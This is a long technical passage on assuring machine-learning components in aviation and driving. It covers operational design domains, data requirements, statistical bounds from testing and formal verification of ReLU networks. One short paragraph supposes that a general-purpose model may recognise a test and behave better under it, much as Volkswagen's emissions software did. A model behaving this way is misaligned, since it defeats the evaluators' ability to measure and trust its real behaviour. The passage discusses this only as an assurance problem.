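An error rate applies only under stated conditions. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes an operational design domain by giving a permitted range to each parameter in three groups: the environment (such as temperature or brightness), the operation of the aircraft (such as altitude or pitch), and the health of the system (such as which sensor failures it must tolerate).

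One example is a learned component for take-off that covers speeds from Mach 0 to 0.4 and altitudes from −1,300 to 15,000 feet. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. Either the component is meant to exclude them, or a requirement is missing and someone will discover the omission in service. The developers have too little data from airports below sea level, so they restrict the model to altitudes of zero feet and above. The component's domain is then larger than the model's, so the component needs another way to handle take-offs below sea level.

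Testers can also use the ranges to choose test cases. Kaakai and colleagues distinguish edge cases, where one parameter is at its limit, from corner cases, where several are, and require correct behaviour in both. Outliers fall outside the domain. Novelties are harder to catch because they fall inside every listed range but differ in some respect that nobody listed. For example, if a pedestrian detector's domain doesn't mention the lens, an image taken through a scratched lens in permitted light and weather looks valid.

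*Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to list such problems for cameras. Experts identify what can degrade the image, including manufacturing differences, ageing, use, the environment and interference from other parts of the car. They divide each factor into a few states, such as no scratches, light scratches and heavy scratches, and remove combinations that can't occur. The team then attaches a named set of conditions to each performance requirement, replacing the vague phrase "perform as required" with something a tester can set up. The factors related to use produce 108 combinations on their own, and all five groups together would produce about 81 million. The team would therefore have to choose the most important combinations, but the paper leaves the method for doing so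 to future work.

Simple ranges also fail to capture how parameters depend on each other. A suitable landing speed, for example, depends on the weather and visibility. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the domain from records of operation instead:

1. They centre a bell-shaped function on each recorded state. Its value is 1 at that state and falls towards 0 with distance. The spacing of the recorded states determines its width.
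2. They combine the functions into a single score, α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)). If two recorded states each contribute 0.5 at some point and the rest contribute nothing, the score there is 0.75.
3. If they have examples of conditions outside the domain, they narrow the most influential functions until the score at each example falls below a chosen limit.
4. They use a separate set of valid records to choose a threshold that wrongly excludes no more than, say, 10 per cent of similar states. Any condition that reaches the threshold counts as inside the domain.

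They tested the method on collision-avoidance systems whose true domains they knew. With the threshold set for 10 per cent, more than 99 per cent of the test conditions the method accepted were inside the true domain. But it accepted only 59 per cent of the valid test conditions for the vertical system and 46 per cent for the horizontal one. The 10 per cent limit applies to states that resemble the records, and large parts of both domains had no records.

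This caution is useful, but the method includes every state in which the system has operated, whether or not it was safe, so any dangerous state in the records becomes part of the domain. Christensen and colleagues therefore intend the method to support expert judgement. It would be particularly useful for checking a domain that experts have already written. In the earlier example, records of cargo aircraft taking off above Mach 0.4 would reveal the missing requirement.

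### Requirements for the data

The team can now say what the data must contain. AMLAS requires it to consider relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy, and to keep the verification data separate. For the pedestrian detector, this could look as follows:

| Property | Example of a requirement | Check | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images show crossings of types found on UK roads, from a camera like the car's | Compare the source of the images with the intended roads, camera and mounting | Good test results, then errors at unfamiliar crossings |
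| Completeness | Images cover the listed light, weather, distances and degrees of concealment | Count the images for each combination | Empty combinations; errors cluster in those conditions |
| Balance | No relevant group or feature has too few examples | Count examples and compare error rates by group | A good overall score hides a poor one for a rare group |
| Accuracy | Each labelled box contains the whole pedestrian and is at most 10% larger than necessary in any dimension | Experts relabel a random sample | The model repeats the labellers' omissions, or correct detections count as errors |
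| Independence | Developers never see the verification data | Inspect access records and search for shared or near-identical images | Verification results are much better than results in service |

Gauerhof and colleagues applied their data requirements to JAAD, a public collection of driving videos. The cameras' resolution and position were suitable, but the collection failed to meet most of the other requirements. It had no footage from the UK and therefore no pelican crossings, which are British crossings with push-button signals. It also lacked fog, running pedestrians and images affected by component failures. Most pedestrians were much closer than 50 metres. There was little information about how the labels had been checked.

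Gauerhof and colleagues trained a pedestrian detector on the JAAD dataset and measured its log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed pedestrians over a range of false-alarm settings. For pedestrians in full view, the rate was 8 per cent when they were 100 to 200 pixels tall in the image, but 47 per cent when they were 50 to 75 pixels tall. Distant pedestrians look small, so the detector was weakest at the distances where detection mattered most. Small objects are harder to detect, but the shortage of distant pedestrians in the data probably contributed too.

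Completeness quickly becomes hard to achieve. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a system that recognises 43 types of road sign, at 7 times of day, in 7 kinds of weather and with 8 degrees of concealment. That makes 16,856 combinations, without counting distance or damage to the sign. They accept that most practical systems will have gaps, and ask the team to list the gaps and explain why they are tolerable. Some scenes, such as a child running in front of a fast car, are too dangerous to stage. The team can simulate them, but must then show that the differences between the simulation and reality don't matter.

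Neighbouring frames of a video are almost identical, so a random split of the images would put nearly the same picture in both the training and verification sets, and the two sets would not be independent. The JAAD images cover only five locations, and most of the videos come from one of them. A team should therefore keep whole locations out of training. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) also calls for independent testers to verify the model before deployment.

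Two of these aims conflict. Hawkins and colleagues want verification data to concentrate on difficult conditions and push the model until it fails, but Pai's error rate is meaningful only if the test data contain each condition about as often as it occurs in service. A test set full of fog and half-hidden pedestrians is good for finding weaknesses, but its error rate doesn't estimate the failure rate on the road. To estimate that rate, the team needs a separate representative set or must weight the results by how common each condition is.

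### Tasks with and without a specification

These requirements specify how often the detector must find a pedestrian, but none defines "pedestrian". How much the missing definition matters depends on the task.

Some tasks, such as reproducing the collision-avoidance table, have an exact specification. Even then, the team has to specify how the model should behave between the table's grid points and validate the table itself.

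Other tasks have a partial specification. One example is a network that predicts a car's stopping distance from its speed and the state of the road. Engineers can't write down the right answer for every road surface, but they know that the distance can't be shorter than physics allows and must not fall as speed rises (a property called monotonicity). These rules exclude some errors, but a network that satisfies them can still be useless. For example, a network that always predicted 200 metres would satisfy both rules at ordinary speeds.

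Nobody has written a rule that separates every image of a pedestrian from every image of a statue, a poster or a coat on a stand, so examples are the only specification for recognising pedestrians. Hawkins and colleagues call the difference between what people intend and what they can write down a "semantic gap", and consider it very hard to formalise a complete set of requirements in an open environment. Developers are often glad to leave requirements implicit in the data. This works tolerably well for common situations, but less well for dangerous events, which are rare and so have few examples in the data.

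A team can still write partial specifications for such a task. Pai cites research that derives reliability requirements from human vision: if a change to an image doesn't affect people's ability to recognise its contents, it shouldn't affect the network's either. Physical limits provide other rules, such as that a pedestrian can't move ten metres between two frames. Teams can use such rules to find errors even in unlabelled images. But a detector that consistently overlooks people in wheelchairs could satisfy all of them.

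Opinions differ on how far assurance can go without a specification. Hawkins and colleagues expect developers to write concrete safety requirements even without one, and to justify how they did it. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) is similarly practical and applies ISO/PAS 8800, which covers AI safety in road vehicles, to a learned object detector. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, uses ISO/PAS 8800 to outline a dependable person detector for industry, but holds that technical and legal obstacles still keep AI out of safety-critical settings. Hodge and colleagues warn that autonomous systems lack well-understood safety guarantees. They note that a model may fail to learn a rare traffic sign that belongs to its operational design domain, and they want systems to monitor for unfamiliar inputs in service.

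Pai's formula helps explain why high assurance is so difficult to achieve. Suppose that missing a No Entry sign were hazardous and the budget were one missed sign in 10 million encounters. The formula would then permit a miss rate of almost 4 per cent per image. But the network would exhaust the budget if one encounter in 10 million involved a scene in which it always misses the sign. Without a specification, the team can't list all such scenes, and it is unlikely to have examples of them. Claiming high assurance for a perception network on its own therefore isn't justified at present. It is more realistic to design the system so that the network's share of the safety requirement is small.

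People expect a trustworthy system to be more than safe, and the other properties they expect can be even harder to specify. Developers of general-purpose models have the least guidance because, as *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) observes, their field has no established standards from which to derive safety requirements.

*Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements* (Villamizar, Mendez and Kalinowski, 2025) proposes combining two existing methods, PerSpecML and AMDiRE. PerSpecML lists 60 concerns that arise in machine-learning projects, such as bias and explainability, and helps a team decide which apply. AMDiRE provides templates that show where to record each requirement and who is responsible for it. In the paper's example, a company builds a system to screen job applications. Data scientists, recruiters, lawyers and regulators identify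 their concerns together, and the team records requirements such as a plain-language explanation for every decision.

This would help a team avoid overlooking a concern or leaving no one responsible for it. However, the proposal is at an early stage, and its authors have not yet tested it on a real project. Its example requirements also lack details that a tester needs. A tester can check that every decision comes with an explanation, but not whether the explanation is good enough. For fairness, the team would have to choose a measure, the groups to compare and a limit, for instance that the rejection rates for suitable applicants from any two groups differ by no more than two percentage points. It would then need to define a suitable applicant, and may have only past hiring decisions on which to base the definition.

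## Testing the trained model and stating what the tests show

Testers check the trained model against each requirement. They must also work out how much the results prove, because a model that passes 10,000 tests can still fail in service.

### The test procedure

The verification stage of AMLAS gives a procedure that a team can follow under any lifecycle:

1. Appoint testers who did not develop the model. Hawkins and colleagues match the degree of separation to the risk, so a critical model may need testers from another team or organisation.
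2. Keep the verification data away from the developers and log how. Developers who see these data tend to fix the particular examples and leave the general weakness in place.
3. Write at least one test for every requirement and run it in each region of the operational design domain. Include the boundaries and any conditions known to cause trouble.
4. Add tests where the results are unclear. Suppose a network that predicts stopping distances is safe at all but three of the tested values. The testers then take more readings around those three to find where the unsafe regions begin and end.
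5. Record every failure with its input, the conditions, the requirement it broke and the probable cause.

Testers usually have to hypothesize about why a model makes an error, because a neural network has no faulty line of code to find. If most of the misread images contain bright sunlight, the testers can brighten other images and see whether the model misreads those too. If it does, the developers can collect more sunlit images and retrain the model. Any test example they use to diagnose or fix errors becomes development data, so the testers need new examples for the next round.

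### Searching for failures

Testers can also look for inputs that make the model fail. They might blur an image that the model classifies correctly until its output changes, which shows how much dirt on the lens the model can tolerate. DeepRoad, a tool that Hawkins and colleagues describe, generates driving scenes and looks for inconsistent behaviour. If the steering angle differs greatly between a dry road and the same road in rain, at least one output is probably wrong, and testers can detect this without labelling the images. Testers can also search for failures in simulation, although simulators often leave out sensor effects such as laser reflections.

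An attacker can calculate small changes to an input that reverse the model's answer. Kapusta and colleagues call for red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. They warn that specialised reviews can miss these altered inputs, because security testers may examine only the ordinary software and a safety board only the machinery.

Wiesbrock (2026) argues in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that one counterexample does not make a model defective, since researchers can apparently always find one. That is reasonable for a contrived input, but if the failure comes from an ordinary scene, the testers should find out how common such scenes are.

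A failure rate must come from a representative sample. Wiesbrock gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94 per cent on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86 per cent if those numbers are swapped. In Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, its true accuracy is 90.7 per cent.

### What a clean record proves

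Suppose that a model fails each test with probability p, independently of the other tests. The chance that it passes n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small

If a model passes 10,000 tests without a failure, what statisticians call the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on its failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5 per cent. For a best estimate rather than a bound, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses (failures + 1)/(tests + 2), which gives about 1 in 10,000.

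The system that warns pilots of No Entry signs is allowed to miss at most one sign in 5,000. To show that it meets this limit, its testers need about 15,000 encounters (3 × 5,000) without a miss. If the system misses one sign, the multiplier rises from 3 to 4.7, and they need about 24,000 encounters in total. They should fix the number of tests in advance, because a team that stops as soon as the results look good will overstate its confidence.

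The upper bound on the failure rate also depends on the formula used. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certifying AI systems with Hoeffding's inequality, which is more general than the rule of three. For 10,000 tests without a failure, it gives a bound of 1.2 per cent, about 40 times the figure from the rule of three. By the paper's own account, such caution could force developers to abandon models that are safe enough. The exact calculation is better for simple pass-or-fail results.

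The rule of three depends on several assumptions:

- The tests contain the same mix of conditions as service.
- A failure on one test does not make a failure on another more likely.
- The model and its failure probability stay the same, in tests and in service.
- The testers recognise every failure.
- Nobody has used the test data to develop or choose the model.

### One failure in a billion hours

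For a system that runs continuously and fails at a constant rate λ, the chance of no failure in t hours is e^(−λt), so the bound on λ after t failure-free hours is 3/t. Supporting a claim of at most one failure in a billion hours therefore requires three billion failure-free hours, or about 342 years with 1,000 units running day and night. The target is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, according to a calculation cited in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

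Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined several ways to avoid this much testing. One was to extrapolate from how the failure probability falls as programmers remove bugs. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first correction and 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

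One proposal for reducing the hours of testing was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote on the output. If the versions fail independently, the chance that two fail together is tiny. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testers would therefore have to prove that joint failures are rare enough, which would take about as many hours as they had hoped to save.

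Littlewood and Strigini used a Bayesian analysis to examine how much evidence other than testing could help. An assessor starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it with test results. An assessor with no prior information who sees 1,000 hours without a failure should give even odds that the system will survive another 1,000. To claim a median time to failure of a million hours after the same test, the assessor must have more or less believed the claim beforehand. A good development method gives limited support for such a belief. If ten earlier projects using the method all succeeded, an assessor with no other information should put the chance of success for the next at 11/12.

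In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini found that their earlier basic message still held. They rejected the fixed limits that others had attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but confidence in the results depends on the simulator and on the program that checks the answers. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the simulator omits a cause of dangerous failures, no number of simulated hours can raise confidence much above 99 per cent.

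Later work uses conservative Bayesian inference to make better use of limited prior evidence. The assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below some value, and the calculation assumes the worst case consistent with it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports that this could reduce the test mileage for a self-driving car to a feasible level if confidence is already fairly high. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, warn that if the assessor starts with too little confidence, even favourable results will eventually reduce it.

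*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme that combines this method with staged deployment. The operator limits the risk at first, for example by running only a few vehicles, and relies on stronger predictions as the record of safe operation grows. This is sensible, although the first users and the people around them bear the greatest uncertainty. It also suits learned components, because an assessor can't read their weights and has only a short service history to go on, so there is little reason for strong confidence at the start.

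### How the assumptions fail for learned components

Test data may differ from the data a model meets in use. Distribution shift is a change in the statistical pattern of the data between development and use. Hodge and colleagues describe one form, covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct answer for each input does not, for example when a team trains a vision model on daytime images and uses it at night. Faulty sensors, unexpected weather and biased sampling can also cause it.

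Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied a system that finds cars in laser scans and rejects detections that are too uncertain. They set the rejection threshold in clear weather so that, on average, no more than 10 per cent of the accepted detections in a scan would be wrong. In one comparison, that average was 9 per cent in clear weather and 17 per cent in rain. A standard score for how well the system separates right from wrong detections rose slightly in rain, so a tester using only that score would have missed the problem. The rain data came from only 24 scenes, which also differed in location and traffic, so the figures don't show that rain caused the increase in errors.

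A small gap in the test data can account for most of the bound on a model's failure rate. Suppose a model passes all 10,000 of its tests, but none of them cover snow, which makes up 1 per cent of service, and nobody knows how the model performs in it. The model might fail every time it snows, so the bound on its overall failure rate rises from 0.03 per cent to about 1.03 per cent.

Failures on scans from the same scene can be correlated, so those scans should not be counted as independent tests. The validation set of nuScenes, a public driving dataset that Patel and Jung used, contains 6,019 scans but only 150 scenes, each about 20 seconds long. If every scan counted as an independent test and the model had no failures, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.05 per cent. Counting scenes instead raises the bound to 2 per cent. Patel and Jung calculate that even a 1 per cent bound needs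 at least 299 independent scenes for each condition, such as rain.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlation between test results leads to dangerously optimistic claims. Salako and Zhao found that a record without failures can justify less confidence than a record with some. A plausible reason is that an unbroken run of successes may only show that each result tends to repeat the last, while isolated failures are evidence against such repetition.

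A model that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 299 tests without a failure. If a team tries 20 such models through repeated tuning and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. The team can restore 95 per cent confidence by doubling the number of tests to about 600, as long as the developers learn only whether each model passed. If they study the individual failures, they need new test data.

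**Models that recognise a test.** The inputs to a collision-avoidance network don't show whether an encounter is a test, but a general-purpose model may respond differently to a prompt that looks like one. Conventional software has done this: Volkswagen's diesel engines ran their full emission controls only when the software detected an official test. If a model does the same, a test record with no failures bounds only its failure rate under test, and more tests of the same kind don't help to bound its failure rate in use.

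Such behaviour would break an assumption stated in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), which analyses tests of whether an AI agent can complete a dangerous task with several steps. Suppose the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four steps. If every failure sends it back to the start, then with 97.5 per cent confidence its chance of completing the task is at most 1 per cent over 169 attempted steps. If it keeps its progress, the same limit holds over only 10 attempted steps. Both results depend on the assumption that the agent's chance of success at each step is never higher in deployment than in the tests, and the tests can't check this.

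### Bounds based on the training data

Pai shows that for a yes-or-no task in which every mistake counts equally, a model's expected error on new inputs is exactly its failure probability. A tight generalisation bound would therefore let a team base a reliability claim on training error alone. But training selects a model because its training error is low. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the bound must therefore cover many models that training could have produced, which makes it loose.

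Classical bounds, like the one EASA quotes, are often vacuous (too loose to be informative) for modern networks, as *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) reports. Newer bounds are somewhat more informative. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives a bound for Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, on its average error in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). The measured error was 6.43 bits, equivalent to guessing among about 86 equally likely tokens. The bound was 13.60 bits, equivalent to guessing among about 12,400. Guessing among the whole vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens would give an error of 17.97 bits.

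The bound is therefore informative but far too loose to show that a model is reliable enough for a safety-related use. Like other standard generalisation bounds, it also doesn't cover distribution shift.

### Wording the result

A test report should make clear which of four claims it supports. For the No Entry sign system, they might read as follows:

| Claim | Example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
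| No failure was seen | The testers saw no missed sign in 15,000 encounters | A complete test log |
| The model passed the suite | The network met every limit in the test plan | Limits set in advance and a result for each |
| Failures will be rare in use | With 95 per cent confidence, the system misses fewer than one sign in 5,000 in the stated conditions | Representative, independent tests of the final system, on data that nobody used for tuning |
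| Failure is impossible | The system will confirm every sign in the stated conditions | A check of every possible input, or a proof that covers them all |

A model can pass a test suite despite some failures. The sign network, for example, may miss a sign in one image out of ten and still pass. A pass also doesn't show that failures will be rare, because the suite may contain too few tests or the wrong mix of conditions.

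Testing can support the fourth claim only when there are few enough inputs to try them all. Engineers can test every grid point of the horizontal collision-avoidance system, but an aircraft will usually be between those points. To rule out failures there, they need a mathematical proof that covers every input in a region.

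## Proving properties of a trained network

In formal verification, engineers specify a property and run a verifier, a program that analyses the network's weights. The verifier proves that the property holds throughout a region of inputs, finds an input that breaks it, or stops without an answer. A proof avoids most of the assumptions behind a statistical bound, but engineers have to state the property exactly, and the computation can take far too long.

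### The form of a property

Let f be the network, X a set of inputs and Y a set of acceptable outputs. The verifier tries to prove that:

for every x in X, f(x) is in Y

An input in X whose output lies outside Y is a counterexample. One counterexample disproves the property, and anyone can check it by running the network once. To prove the property, the verifier has to show that no counterexample exists.

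Researchers often study local robustness, the property that no input within a fixed distance of a given input changes the network's answer. X contains the inputs within that distance, and Y contains the outputs that give the original answer. For an image, the distance is usually a limit ε on the change to each colour value. If ε is 2/255, each value may rise or fall by up to 2 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

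A monotonicity property compares a network's outputs on two inputs. For example, the predicted stopping distance must not fall as speed rises on the same road. To check this, the verifier analyses two copies of the network together, which doubles the size of the problem. X then contains pairs of inputs in which the second speed is at least as high as the first, and Y contains pairs of distances in which the second is at least as long as the first.

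A property can also express an operating rule. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked whether prototype networks for ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft, could ever advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder was directly ahead. Here X is a range of distances, angles and speeds, and Y contains every set of scores for which an advisory other than "clear of conflict" is chosen.

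### Three bounds for one small network

A network with two inputs is enough to show how verifiers work. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

ReLU, a function used in many networks, leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. A unit is active when its input is positive and inactive when its input is negative. Suppose an engineer needs to prove that y never exceeds 2.5.

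The quickest method is interval arithmetic, which follows the lowest and highest possible values through the network. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between −2 and 2, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 2, and y is at most 4. This bound is true but too loose to prove the property, because interval arithmetic ignores that both units share the same x₂. h₁ can reach 2 only when x₂ is 1, and h₂ only when x₂ is −1, so they can't both reach 2 at once.

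Linear bounds keep track of the shared inputs. For any z between −2 and 2, the graph of ReLU(z) lies on or below the straight line z/2 + 1. Replacing each unit with its line gives:

y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

The two x₂ terms cancel, and the bound falls from 4 to 3. Engineers call both methods bound propagation. Each step can only overestimate the possible outputs, so a bound of 2.5 or less would prove the property, but a bound of 3 neither proves nor disproves it.

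A verifier also needs lower bounds. ReLU(z) is at least a × z for any slope a between 0 and 1. Setting a = 1 for both units gives a lower bound of −2 on y, while a = 0 gives 0, the true minimum. The best slopes are less obvious in a large network, so some verifiers search for them automatically.

The exact answer comes from considering whether each unit is active. Once that is fixed, the network is an ordinary linear formula:

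| h₁ | h₂ | Formula for y | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Active | 2x₁ | 2 |
| Active | Inactive | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| Inactive | Active | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 |

The maximum is therefore 2, which the network reaches at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, for example. The property holds.

A network with n ReLU units can have up to 2ⁿ such cases, so verifiers avoid listing them all where possible. Branch and bound splits a problem only where the bounds are too loose to settle it. In the example, the verifier first splits on h₁. If h₁ is inactive, y equals h₂, which is at most (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 and so at most 2. That settles two rows of the table at once. If h₁ is active, the linear bound is still 3, so the verifier also splits on h₂ and gets a bound of 2 in both cases, having examined three cases in total instead of four. In a large network, one good bound can settle a very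 large number of cases.

A verifier can also split the input region. If it cuts the range of x₂ into strips of width w and applies interval arithmetic to each strip, the bound on y becomes 2 + w. Four strips of width 0.5 are therefore enough to prove the property without splitting on any unit. This works well for a collision-avoidance network with five inputs, but halving the range of each of an image's thousands of pixels would produce far too many pieces.

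### Constraint solvers and Reluplex

Another approach is to describe the network as a list of constraints and ask a general-purpose solver for a counterexample. In the small network, let z₁ be x₁ + x₂. A variable d, which must be 0 or 1, records whether the first unit is active:

h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ z₁, h₁ ≤ 2d, h₁ ≤ z₁ + 2(1 − d)

These constraints force h₁ to equal z₁ when d is 1 and 0 when d is 0. The engineer does the same for the second unit and adds the constraint y > 2.5. If the solver correctly finds that no values satisfy every constraint, the property holds. This method is called mixed-integer linear programming. Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers use a related method that combines logical choices with arithmetic.

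The choice of 0 or 1 makes the problem hard. Without it, the constraints would be linear, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, could usually solve them quickly. Katz and colleagues tested several solvers on eight simple problems about ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours for each problem. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three. Of the four SMT solvers, two solved two problems each and the other two solved none.

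Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues built, solved all eight. It extends the simplex method by delaying the choices. It stores the values before and after each ReLU as separate variables and temporarily allows them to violate the ReLU relation. For instance, a candidate solution might have z₁ at 0 but h₁ at 2. Reluplex repairs one such violation at a time, although each repair can disturb other values. It splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. As the search continues, tighter bounds fix many units as either active or inactive. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10 per cent of the units settled all the others.

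They also proved that no such shortcut is likely to work every time, because the verification problem for ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their proof starts from 3-SAT, a problem for which no known algorithm is fast in every case. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. Writing true as 1 and false as 0, a ReLU network can compute:

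1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

A ReLU network can encode a 3-SAT problem by computing a value for each of the n clauses, 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false, and adding these values. The clauses have a solution exactly when some input makes the total equal n, and extra units ensure that only inputs very close to 0 or 1 count. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. This result is about the worst case, and useful networks are often much easier to verify.

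Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on 45 ACAS Xu networks with 300 ReLU units each. Unlike the reduced networks that Christensen and colleagues studied, these take both aircraft's speeds as inputs, and the advisory with the lowest score is selected.

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit if the intruder is distant and much slower | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished |
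| 2. "Clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory in similar conditions | 36 | 1 proved, 35 broken |
| 3 and 4. The network never advises "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead | 42 each | All proved |
| 5. The network advises "strong right" if the intruder is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved |
| 7. The network never advises a strong turn if vertical separation is large | 1 | Unfinished |
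| 8. After "weak left", with large vertical separation, the network advises "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Broken |
| 6, 9 and 10. The advice is consistent in a particular region | 1 each | All proved |

The counterexample to property 8 confirmed a disagreement between the network and the original lookup table that simulations had also shown, and the developers planned to retrain the network. The proofs are more informative than the earlier tests in 1.5 million simulated encounters, because each proof covers a continuous range of inputs and the tests left gaps between encounters.

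Running time depended heavily on the size of the region. The successful proofs of property 1 took about 110 hours in total. Katz and colleagues also checked local robustness around five inputs. For one input, proving robustness within a distance of 0.01 took 6 seconds, while proving it within 0.1 took about four hours. For another, Reluplex proved robustness at 0.025 but found a counterexample at 0.05, so an engineer can't assume that a distance that is safe around one input is safe around others.

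### What verifiers can do in 2026

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition that compares verifiers. The organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, 0 for no answer and −150 for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if it is right more than 93.75 per cent of the time. The organisers group instances into benchmarks and scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

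Thirteen tools took part. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and its maximum score was 2,400. The table shows the four leading tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier.

| Tool | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Instances solved | Wrong answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% | 1 | 2,344 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% | 0 | 2,279 |
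| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% | 0 | 1,814 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78% | 94 | 1,726 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 46% | 14 | 665 |

α,β-CROWN, developed mainly at the University of Illinois, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. It had also won in the previous year, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

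The share of instances solved makes verification look easier than it is. Almost a third of the instances involve two sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. The teams also know the benchmarks in advance and choose their tools' settings, so an engineer with a new network may do worse. SuperSimple gives a rough idea of what someone without specialist knowledge could achieve. It searches for a counterexample, tries linear bounds without splitting, and stops if neither settles the question.

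Verification tools have clearly improved on the ACAS Xu networks. The 2026 competition included the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 instances. Three tools solved them all within the limit of 116 seconds per instance, including the property 7 instance that Reluplex couldn't finish. They proved the property in 139 instances and found counterexamples in the other 47. The whole set takes less than six hours even if every instance uses its full time, so a team could repeat it after each retraining.

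Verifiers also handle some industrial networks well. Collins Aerospace supplied three networks that use recent sensor readings to estimate how much life a mechanical component, such as a bearing, has left. Some of the properties limit how far the estimate may move when readings change by 5 to 40 per cent. Others require the estimate to be monotonic or to fall within an expected range. Seven tools solved all 62 instances, and 17 of the properties were false. Developers can use failures like these to identify exactly which readings to investigate.

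### Why size is a poor guide to difficulty

The largest network in the competition was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The tool α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the network's properties. A vision transformer processes an image in patches and computes how strongly each patch should influence the others. α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 properties of vision transformers with two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters.

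| Networks | Parameters | Input values | Result for α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 proved |
| Two-level lattice networks | Up to 67 million | 2 | 20 proved and 12 counterexamples, out of 32 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | None proved and 36 counterexamples, out of 45 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 proved |
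| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 proved and 47 counterexamples, out of 186 |

One reason is the size of X. Some of the VGG16 properties let only a single pixel change, while the transformer properties let every colour value change. When only one pixel can change, most of VGG16's units are always active or always inactive, so a verifier can treat them as linear and has few left to split into cases.

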